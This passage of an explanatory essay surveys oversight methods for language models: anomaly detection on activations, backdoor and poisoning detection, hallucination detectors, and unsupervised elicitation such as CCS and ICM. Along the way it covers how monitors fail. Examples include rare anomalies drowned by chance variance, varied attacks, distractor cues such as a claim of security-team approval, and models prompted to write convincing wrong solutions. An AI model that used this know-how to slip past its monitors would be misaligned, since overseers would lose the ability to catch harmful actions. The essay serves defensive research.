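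EleutherAI has described the data for the batch methods in two ways. Its second progress report says that these methods had easy normal and easy quirky examples in training, which would mean that they learned from a separate collection rather than the test cases. But the paper and EleutherAI's first progress report both say that the detectors received the test set itself, with each case marked only as trusted or test. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, a summary by EleutherAI, also refers to methods that evaluate entire batches of test data. The paper's description is the one to rely on because it fits the paper's best batch score, which measures how the test data vary.

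### Two scores

The standard inductive score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the trusted average in units of the trusted data's own spread. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the trusted activations, the squared distance of a case $x$ is

$$m(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

A deviation of two units raises the anomaly score much more in a direction where trusted cases hardly vary than in one where they often vary by that much. The score uses nothing from the test batch.

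The best batch method is a quantum entropy score, which Johnston and colleagues adapted from *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), a method for finding poisoned images in training data. Poisoned images share a feature that the attacker planted, so their activations tend to differ from the clean ones in the same direction, which increases the spread of the whole collection along that direction. The score identifies this extra spread and gives more weight to deviations along it.

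The first step is to rescale every case with the trusted statistics, $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$, so that trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. Hayase and colleagues had no trusted set and estimated these statistics from the contaminated data with methods that resist outliers, while EleutherAI could compute them directly. The second step is to measure the spread of the rescaled batch,

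$$\tilde{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top$$

and to turn it into a matrix of weights, $Q$, and a score for each case:

$$Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(\tilde{\Sigma}-I)}{\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert_2-1}\right), \qquad \tau(z) = \frac{z^\top Q\, z}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}$$

Here $\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert_2$ is the variance in the direction where the batch is most stretched, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the score favors that direction. With $\alpha = 0$ all directions count equally, and the ranking is the same as with the Mahalanobis distance. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the most stretched direction counts. Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$ throughout.

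### How a batch can reverse a ranking

A simple example is a model with only two activations, rescaled so that across trusted cases they are uncorrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Case A lies at (3, 0) and case B at (0, 2.5). Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 9 and 6.25, so an inductive detector ranks A as more suspicious, regardless of the other cases in the test batch.

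Now suppose that a third of the batch comes from one repeated attack whose activations are centered on B's position. The vertical variance rises from 1 to about 3.1, while the horizontal variance stays at 1. With $\alpha = 4$, vertical deviations get a weight of $e^4$, or about 55, and horizontal ones get a weight of 1. B now scores 6.1 and A scores 0.16. This reverses the earlier ranking, and the new ranking is correct because B belongs to the attack.

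But the calculation doesn't depend on whether the prompts are attacks. If a third of the users had started writing in Portuguese, and their Portuguese prompts produced activations centered on the same position, every number would be the same. B would be a harmless question in Portuguese with a score of 6.1. If A were a real attack, its score of 0.16 would put it below an ordinary case at (0, 0.5), which scores 0.25.

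The formula also divides by the size of the largest excess, so the weights in this example would be 55 and 1 even if the vertical variance had risen only to 1.01. The score always gives extra weight to some direction, however weak the evidence, and it cannot abstain when a batch looks unfamiliar.

EleutherAI's tests contain harmless shifts of this kind, and the results are mixed. On the population questions, it found that the strongest direction of variation in one middle layer of the model separated Alice from Bob. The second strongest separated easy questions from hard ones, and may just have tracked the size of the city. The score worked because the attack-like difference between Alice and Bob was larger than the harmless one between easy and hard questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy data and over 99% were "false" in the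 hard data. No method did well there, and two of the batch methods did worse than guessing.

### What the batch added on Mistral

The first model was Mistral 7B, a small open language model. The table compares the AUROC of the best inductive score with that of quantum entropy on each task, and does the same for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The best inductive score on Llama was the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a case is compared with its nearest neighbors in the trusted data.

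| Task | Mistral, each case alone | Mistral, whole batch | Llama, each case alone | Llama, whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.583* | 0.622* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.558* | 0.571* |
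| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.572* | 0.386* |
| Mean over all tasks | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.762 | 0.791 |

\* Llama did not learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on these tasks.

The mean of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral comes from EleutherAI's first report. The later paper reports 0.816 for the same type of detector, and its best inductive detector is a different one, at 0.852. Using the test batch therefore raises the mean score by between 0.065 and 0.084.

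About nine-tenths of the smaller figure comes from two tasks, sentiment and sentence inference. On the arithmetic, population and hemisphere questions, the inductive score was already at or near 1, so there was almost no room for the batch to improve it.

The gain on sentiment could matter a great deal in practice. If the suspicion scores of normal and anomalous cases both follow bell curves of equal width, raising the AUROC from 0.687 to 0.975 increases the share of anomalies caught from about 1% to about 38% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On sentence inference, a detector with the improved AUROC of 0.814 would still catch only about 3%.

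An inductive detector did better than that on sentence inference, reaching 0.957, by using different information about the model. It used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the network affected the answer. Quantum entropy helped little or not at all with such features. Averaged over the tasks, its best result with them was 0.840, while the best inductive detector reached 0.852. A developer with a weak detector may therefore gain as much by examining something else inside the model as by examining more cases.

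Two other methods with the same access to the test batch did worse on average than the Mahalanobis distance. One fits a bell-shaped distribution to the trusted data and another to the test data, then scores each case by how much better the test distribution fits it. Its mean AUROC was 0.828. The other method starts from the same two distributions and repeatedly reassigns the test cases between them to try to separate the normal cases from the anomalous ones. Its mean AUROC was 0.778.

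These two means are not quite comparable. Johnston and colleagues report results for the method that averaged 0.778 on only seven of the nine tasks, and the two missing ones are arithmetic tasks, where nearly every method works. Quantum entropy also combined its scores from all the model's layers, while the other two methods used a single layer. Averaging the results for individual layers is fairer, and gives quantum entropy a mean of 0.81, the Mahalanobis distance 0.76 and the first of the two other methods 0.75. So seeing the batch did not help by itself, and the gain came from how quantum entropy used it.

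Johnston and colleagues also split the results by whether Alice and Bob would give the same answer. Quantum entropy scored 0.964 where they disagree and 0.926 where they agree. Checking the model's answers could not produce the second score, because the answers are identical in those cases. This is encouraging for Christiano's idea, but the detector may be responding to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than to the faulty rule. The tests can't distinguish these explanations because the name and the rule always appear together.

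### Llama, and why EleutherAI stopped

EleutherAI held out Llama 3.1 8B while developing its methods, so the Llama results better indicate how those methods would perform on a new model. Quantum entropy still had the highest mean, but its lead over the best inductive detector fell to 0.029. Quantum entropy was perfect on all five arithmetic tasks and averaged 0.58 on the others.

Part of this decline occurred because Llama never learned the quirk on three of the non-arithmetic tasks, which left the detectors no anomalous behavior to find. Without those three tasks, quantum entropy's mean rises to 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the Mahalanobis distance. But Llama did learn the quirk on the population questions, where quantum entropy's score still fell from a perfect 1.000 on Mistral to 0.538 on Llama.

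EleutherAI traced most of the variation to how far apart the model's activations for Alice and Bob are. It measured this separation in each layer as

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{\text{both}})}$$

the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance of the test activations. In Johnston and colleagues' results, no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's.

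A developer would like to know $S$ before trusting a detector, but computing it requires knowing which cases are anomalous. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't require this knowledge, but the variance of the model's outputs accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in $S$. So the unlabeled batch can improve a detector but gives little indication of whether the improved detector works.

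Combining several detectors would not help much either, because detectors that use the same activations mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with those of a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features.

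EleutherAI said it set the work aside because the results were not promising. Llama was less quirky than Mistral, but detection failed on some tasks where Llama was still unambiguously quirky. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that its methods would not reliably detect. It said it might return to the problem if it came up with a compelling and significantly new approach. Johnston and colleagues are slightly more positive and think the methods may be useful where stakes are low.

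### When anomalies repeat, and when they are rare

EleutherAI argues that a batch should help when a system goes wrong in only a few ways, because a large batch will then contain many examples of each, which make one another easier to detect. If there are more ways of going wrong than bad cases, every anomaly may be the only one of its kind, and the rest of the batch won't help detect it. The quirky models are a favorable test for using the batch, because Bob follows a single rule in each task.

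Experiments by Hayase and colleagues support the argument. They added 500 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones, which taught an image classifier to label trucks as deer whenever one particular pixel was altered. The attack worked on 94% of altered test images, and an older defense, which looks only along the one direction of greatest variance, reduced this to 0.4%. When they split the same 500 images between two different pixels, the attack still worked on 91% of altered test images after the older defense, and with three pixels it worked on 97%. SPECTRE, which uses the quantum entropy score, reduced the figure to zero in all three cases, so the score can cope with a few kinds of anomaly at once. But two or three kinds are still very few, and an attacker who knows about the batch has every reason to vary the attack.

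Rarity is the bigger obstacle for an overseer. The main tests by Hayase and colleagues had one poisoned image for about every 10 to 80 clean ones. Johnston and colleagues say they reverse the assumption that anomalies are rare, and their test sets mix Bob-like cases freely with Alice-like ones. A monitor looking for 10 bad interactions among 100,000 a day would face much rarer anomalies than those in these tests.

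To see how different, suppose all the anomalies are of one kind and lie $\delta$ standard deviations from the trusted mean in the same direction. If they make up a share $\theta$ of the batch, the variance in that direction is

$$1 + \theta\delta^2$$

With $\delta = 4$, this is 9 when half the batch is anomalous, which is easy to detect, but only 1.0016 when one case in 10,000 is anomalous.

Chance alone produces much larger excesses. Each layer of these networks has thousands of activations, and among so many directions some will have excess variance in any finite sample. A standard result in random matrix theory puts the largest variance in a batch of $n$ normal cases with $d$ activations each at about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, which is 1.45 for 100,000 cases and 4,096 activations. The anomalies begin to stand out only when $\theta\delta^2$ exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$, so all ten would have to lie about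 45 standard deviations from the mean. Pooling a month of traffic lowers this to about 19, if the attack stays the same all month.

A developer could make bad interactions easier to detect by applying the anomaly score only to interactions that the monitor already flags as suspicious. If eight of the ten bad interactions are among the 1,000 that the monitor scores highest, their share rises from 0.01% to 0.8%. If the developer also reduces each case to its 100 most important directions, similar to what Hayase and colleagues do, the anomaly score could detect anomalies a little over 6 standard deviations out. The trusted data would then have to consist of harmless cases that the monitor also scores highly, because otherwise the entire batch would look unusual. This approach would still miss the two bad interactions that the monitor had missed, and the reduction might discard the direction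 that distinguishes the bad interactions from the harmless ones.

### A hallucination detector trained on unlabeled answers

Anomalies are far more common when the problem is hallucination, where a language model presents something false as fact. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, train a detector for hallucinations on answers that a model has already given, without labels to say which are true. They treat the collection as a mixture,

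$$P_{\text{unlabeled}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{true}} + \pi\,P_{\text{hallucinated}}$$

in which the hallucinated share $\pi$ is small to moderate.

The method takes the model's activations at the last word of each answer and subtracts their average. It then finds the $k$ directions $v_j$ in which the answers vary most, with strengths $\sigma_j$, and scores each answer's activations $f$ by how far they extend along them:

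$$\zeta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,\langle f, v_j\rangle^2$$

Du and colleagues assume that truthful answers cluster near the center and hallucinated ones lie farther out. They provisionally label answers that score above a threshold "hallucinated" and the rest "truthful", then train a small neural network on these labels. The trained network classifies each new answer separately, so the detector learns from the unlabeled training data but not from later answers.

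HaloScope, which learned from roughly 500 unlabeled answers, reached an AUROC of 0.786 for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier trained on true labels reached 0.810, and the best competing method, a truth probe that also learns without labels, reached 0.680. HaloScope's advantage over the best competitor was 0.137 on TyDi QA, a reading comprehension test, but less than 0.02 on TriviaQA's trivia questions and on CoQA's conversational questions.

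HaloScope does use some labels, because Du and colleagues choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold with a separate validation set of 100 questions whose answers they can check. These choices matter because the directions of greatest variation could just as well reflect an answer's topic or length, just as the Portuguese prompts stretched the batch in the earlier example. The 100 checked questions protect against this as long as new questions resemble them. A developer who has 100 labels should also compare HaloScope with a classifier trained directly on those labels.

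For each main result, the experiments drew the unlabeled answers, validation questions and test questions from the same dataset. A later work, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), presents HaloScope again and leaves to future research how to train the detector to work when the test data differ from the unlabeled data, as they normally do for a system in use. The assumption of a small to moderate share of hallucinations is reasonable for a chatbot that often gets facts wrong, but the method's success there is little evidence that it could find a kind of misuse that occurs once in 10,000 interactions.

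### A newer detector that needs no batch

More recent work has improved the inductive side. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether trusted cases can account for what a model does on a new one. They make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small changes to its weights. For each copy they record how well it still predicts the right answers on the trusted cases, and how well it still predicts the original model's own answer on the new case. If $\ell$ is the prediction error, $w$ the altered weights, $z_i$ a trusted case and $\hat{y}$ the model's original answer to the new case $x$, the default score is the average correlation

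$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x,\hat{y}; w)\big)$$

When the new case relies on the same internal machinery as the trusted ones, the same changes damage both and the correlation is high. A low correlation suggests that the new case relies on different machinery. Keenan and colleagues argue that hidden misbehavior produces a low correlation because it has to depend on weights that barely affect normal performance, since ordinary testing would otherwise have exposed it.

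They tested the method mainly on backdoors, behaviors that an attacker has trained into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor they tried, including backdoors in models altered so that their activations on triggered inputs look normal. Such models are a serious problem for the Mahalanobis distance and quantum entropy, because both scores are computed only from activations.

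These figures are not directly comparable with EleutherAI's, since a planted backdoor may be easier to detect than Bob's faulty rule. They still weaken the case for using the batch, because an inductive detector with a better signal avoids the risk that other users' traffic will change its results. One drawback of the method is that every new case must pass through many copies of the model. Keenan and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that it detects images unlike those the model was trained on, which they consider an advantage. However, an overseer with the same sensitivity could raise false alarms whenever users began doing something new and harmless.

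## Finding truth in unlabeled statements

EleutherAI's detectors started from trusted cases, and the weekly jailbreak loop started from a month of human labels. People can't supply either one for some of the work that overseers will have to judge. For example, a monitor might have to decide whether a long proof is correct, or whether 20,000 lines of code written by an AI agent contain a hidden weakness, and the best available experts might miss a flaw in either.

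In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue that a language model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that one trained to please human raters may learn to write errors the raters can't detect. Making models larger probably won't solve this, because the problem is what developers train them to do, not their abilities.

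One proposal is to look inside the model. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helps with many tasks, so a model may learn to represent truth in its activations even when its answers are false. An overseer that could read this representation without labels could check answers that people can't. Researchers call such methods unsupervised elicitation.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from a set of yes-or-no questions. The researchers answer each question both ways to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x_i^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x_i^-$). One statement in each pair is true, but the method uses no labels showing which. The researchers run the model on both statements and record its activations $\phi$ at the last word.

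The most obvious difference between the two halves of a pair is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract from each statement the average activations of all statements with the same ending:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

The averages $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ come from the whole batch, so the result for one question depends partly on the other questions.

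A linear probe then turns the normalized activations into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of

$$\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities in a pair add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Both terms are needed because a probe that always outputs 0.5 has zero consistency loss, and one that always outputs 0 has zero confidence loss.

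This formula uses no labels, and a probe that swaps true and false does about as well on it, so someone has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues compared both readings with the correct answers and reported the better one. They also outline a way to decide without labels, using statements joined by "and".

On average across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In a test closer to the method's purpose, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce the model to answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most models, but it reduced the accuracy of asking one model, UnifiedQA, directly from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed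 at about 83%.

### A loss that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy this loss. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $h(q)$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Its two losses are

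$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

The second is zero because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. The total loss cannot go below zero, so this probe is optimal, and it answers every question $q$ with $h(q)$.

The theorem shows that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can compute these functions from a real model's activations or that training would find them. A model may well not represent the number of letters. But the loss doesn't favor truth over any other feature that the model does represent, so which one the probe learns depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

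Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt introduced Alice (unrelated to the Alice of the quirky models) as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of each review, which the researchers had chosen at random. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. A classifier trained on labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations did contain it.

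Alice's opinion fits the loss as well as truth does, because every pair contains one statement that agrees with her and one that doesn't. If she thinks a review is positive, "I think it is positive" agrees with her and "I think it is negative" does not. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probe may have learned something even simpler, such as whether the same word occurs twice.

In a subtler version, Alice never stated an opinion on the text being classified. The prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answer.

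One could try to exclude such features by adding more rules of logic to the loss. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because a capable model can simulate other people's beliefs, which are often consistent too. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could look through them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

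Their results also suggest that the consistency and confidence terms in CCS contribute little. A method called PCA omits them and takes the direction in which the two halves of the pairs differ most, and it mostly makes the same predictions as CCS.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text. If $D$ is a set of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, its score is

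$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; \sum_{i,j} c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$$

The first sum is called mutual predictability. For each example, the researchers prompt the model with all the other labeled examples and record the probability it gives to that example's label. The second sum counts contradictions, with $c = 1$ if two labels cannot both be right. The rules for this are simple, for instance that two different answers to the same math problem cannot both be correct.

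Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

- A: lying is more harmless than honesty
- B: honesty is more harmless than lying
- C: hacking unit tests (making faulty code pass its checks) is more harmless than writing correct code
- D: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

A and B contradict each other, as do C and D. The table adds invented probabilities and sets $\alpha = 1$. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

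| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The last row is the easiest to predict, because a model that has seen three "True" labels assigns a high probability to a fourth. ICM rejects it only because its labels contradict each other. The second row has no contradictions and follows a single concept, but that concept is "more harmful". It scores lower than the first row only because the pretrained model has learned what "harmless" usually means. CCS could not tell true from false because it lacked this information, and ICM depends on it entirely.

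In practice Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$, which gives contradictions little weight in the score. With that value, the last row in this example would score −14 and the first −21. They found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. If the new label contradicts another example's label, the search tries the consistent pairs of labels for the two examples and chooses the pair with the best score. The new label stays if the total score rises. If the score falls by $d$, the label stays with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and declines. A label that lowers the score by 5 would have a 61% chance of staying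 at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. The search can also return to earlier examples and correct their labels. It takes two to four steps per example.

ICM labels a whole batch jointly, so this stage is transductive. Developers can then train the model on the resulting labels, which is a form of self-training.

### What ICM achieved

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on ICM's labels, next to CCS and to training on reference labels.

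| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5%* |
| Which blog post did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

\* Labels from one human annotator per example. The other reference labels are the correct answers.

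On the first two tasks, ICM roughly matched training on correct labels. The last task represents work that models do better than people. Five human annotators reached about 60% accuracy, so human labels would have been a poor guide, and ICM reached 80% without them.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model. They used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model, which scores replies, on these labels and then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A separate reward model rated the two assistants about equal on average. It rated the unsupervised one higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code.

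The reward models themselves differed more. The one trained on ICM's labels was about 6% more accurate than one trained on 512 human labels, but less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000. ICM is therefore most useful when human labels are scarce or poor, the situation it was designed for.

To show what ICM cannot do, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They told the model only to judge which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. This limit is serious for overseers because many of the rules they enforce are a company's own choices. A pretrained model has learned a lot about whether arithmetic is correct but much less about whether a particular company lets its chatbot discuss gambling, and unlabeled conversations don't contain the answer.

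In another experiment, Wen and colleagues randomly altered some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. The models did much better with ICM's labels, which the researchers suspect are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's remaining errors are probably the model's own misconceptions, which self-training would reinforce.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

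*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of ICM matter. The simplest substitute for ICM puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt before asking the model to judge a new one. This closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labeled examples. Because the labels were random, the benefit must have come from showing the model what the task looked like.

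A better substitute combines two parts of ICM. The model labels some examples, and those labels go into the prompt when it labels the next ones. After each round, the researchers remove contradictions by marking as true only the model's most confident answer and any answers that agree with it. This method closed 83% to 100% of the gap, or 91% to 99% when they trained the model on the labels. It is also much faster than ICM, which took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model, while the substitute labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

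Shrivastava and colleagues also give reasons to discount some of ICM's results. On TruthfulQA, the rule for finding contradictions used the correct labels. For example, four answers to one question named London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city that is not a capital. The dataset marks all four false, so the search had to give them the same label, and one obviously wrong answer was enough to get the others labeled false too. On the blog posts, the original prompts ended in a stray space that may have made the model perform worse. When they asked the model directly, it reached about 75%, ten points more than Wen and colleagues had reported, which makes ICM's improvement over direct prompting much smaller.

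They could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code either. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to 46% before the search finished. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

All these experiments used around 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten points, while the unsupervised methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, within one or two passes through the data. Labeling everything once in advance prevented this drop but brought no improvement over the small training set. Shrivastava and colleagues think that a small training set mainly brings out what a model can already do, while a large one teaches it something new, which the model's own labels cannot do. On this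 evidence, a developer using deployment data this way gets most of the benefit from the first few thousand cases.

### Coherent answers are right or wrong together

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability a model gives to the whole set when it predicts each answer given the earlier ones. ICM maximizes a close variant of this quantity. Qiu and colleagues liken the approach to transductive learning.

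Qiu and colleagues prove that, within a family of similar methods, favoring coherent answers gives the best guaranteed accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the true answers. A pretrained model is the natural choice because it is the best available approximation of that process. The guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy in unlikely worst cases, and they caution that another method could do better on typical ones. Any correct information in the labels comes from what the model learned in pretraining, and the unlabeled batch helps extract it.

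One of their examples shows a drawback of judging a batch jointly. A model must guess which sauce somebody uses on burgers and which on fries. It gives a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both, and 17.5% to each of the four pairs that combine mustard or one other sauce on burgers with ketchup or one other sauce on fries. The most coherent answer is mayonnaise twice, which has the best chance of being entirely right but is entirely wrong 70% of the time. Choosing mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries gives more correct answers on average (0.7 compared with 0.6), because each is right 35% of the time. If an overseer judged traffic jointly, one mistaken idea of what is bad could spoil its verdicts on a whole day's traffic.

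Pursuing coherence too far can also reduce accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 math problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy started at 25%. The average run peaked at 46% about halfway through and ended at 36%. They recommend stopping early, which again is difficult without labels.

Another of their experiments is more encouraging for oversight. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to difficult math problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing. When a far weaker model judged each solution by how plausible it looked, it preferred the deceptive ones. The researchers then measured how much more predictable each solution became alongside solutions to about four related problems, and the honest solutions scored higher. Considering solutions together thus helped distinguish honest from deceptive ones where the weak model's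 judgments of single solutions had failed. However, GPT-5 was following an instruction to deceive and had no reason to keep its false solutions consistent with one another.

### Stress tests

Most of the successes above come from convenient datasets, in which about half the statements are true, no other feature is more prominent than truth, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these properties one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

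They also tested an alternative called easy-to-hard generalization. Developers train an overseer on easy tasks that people can label, hoping that what it learns carries over to hard ones. Here, the easy task was judging statements about which of two things is larger. The resulting probe never learns from the unlabeled batch.

**Prominent distractions.** In one test, the model read that a professor favored one of two solutions to a math problem, chosen at random, and then had to say which solution was correct. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra exclamation marks and question marks to one solution lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and changing the grammatical tense lowered it by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model. An attacker could exploit this by writing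 that the security team has already approved a request.

The problem persisted even with clear instructions. With a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. With a prompt about whether comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexually explicit content.

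**Unbalanced batches.** The test most relevant to oversight used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent ran on a computer. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues trained each method on unlabeled batches in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then tested how well it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

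When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, no unsupervised method that learned from the batch exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B, although CCS had reached 0.75 on the 8B model with a balanced batch. The unsupervised probes also had some help from labels, because the researchers scored them in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC.

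Even an AUROC of 0.87 is far from enough. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at that level catches about 7% of malicious sequences at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and one at 0.75 catches less than 2%. The data may also have made the task too easy. More than half of the safe sequences contained at least one command written by a weaker model, while none of the malicious ones did, so a detector could have gained accuracy by recognizing that model's style.

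The normalization step in CCS helps explain why an unbalanced batch is a problem. Suppose the question is always "Is this sequence safe?", and that along some direction in the activations a true statement lies at +1 and a false one at −1. In a balanced batch the "Yes" statements average 0, and subtracting the average changes nothing. If 99% of the sequences are safe, the "Yes" statements average 0.98. After subtraction the true ones lie at 0.02 and the few false ones at −1.98. The variance along this direction is

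$$4s(1-s)$$

where $s$ is the share of safe sequences. It falls from 1 in the balanced batch to 0.04. A feature that splits the batch evenly, such as whether a sequence is long or short, now varies more than truth if it is more than a fifth as strong. If one case in 10,000 is bad, as in the running example, a fiftieth is enough. Canavan and colleagues found that length was already a distraction in the balanced batch.

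This explanation is incomplete. When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and PCA probes only on incorrect math solutions, the probes did at least as well as with a balanced batch, and the researchers could not say why. Training only on correct solutions made the probes significantly worse, as expected. An overseer's training data would normally resemble the correct-only batch, because nearly everything it sees is acceptable.

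**Questions without an answer.** In the third test, the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. An ideal overseer would be confident about the math and undecided about the politics. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were about equally confident on both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, reports that the method that reuses its own labels ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. An overseer with this fault could not be relied on to abstain and pass a case to a person when it should.

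### Why these failures stay silent

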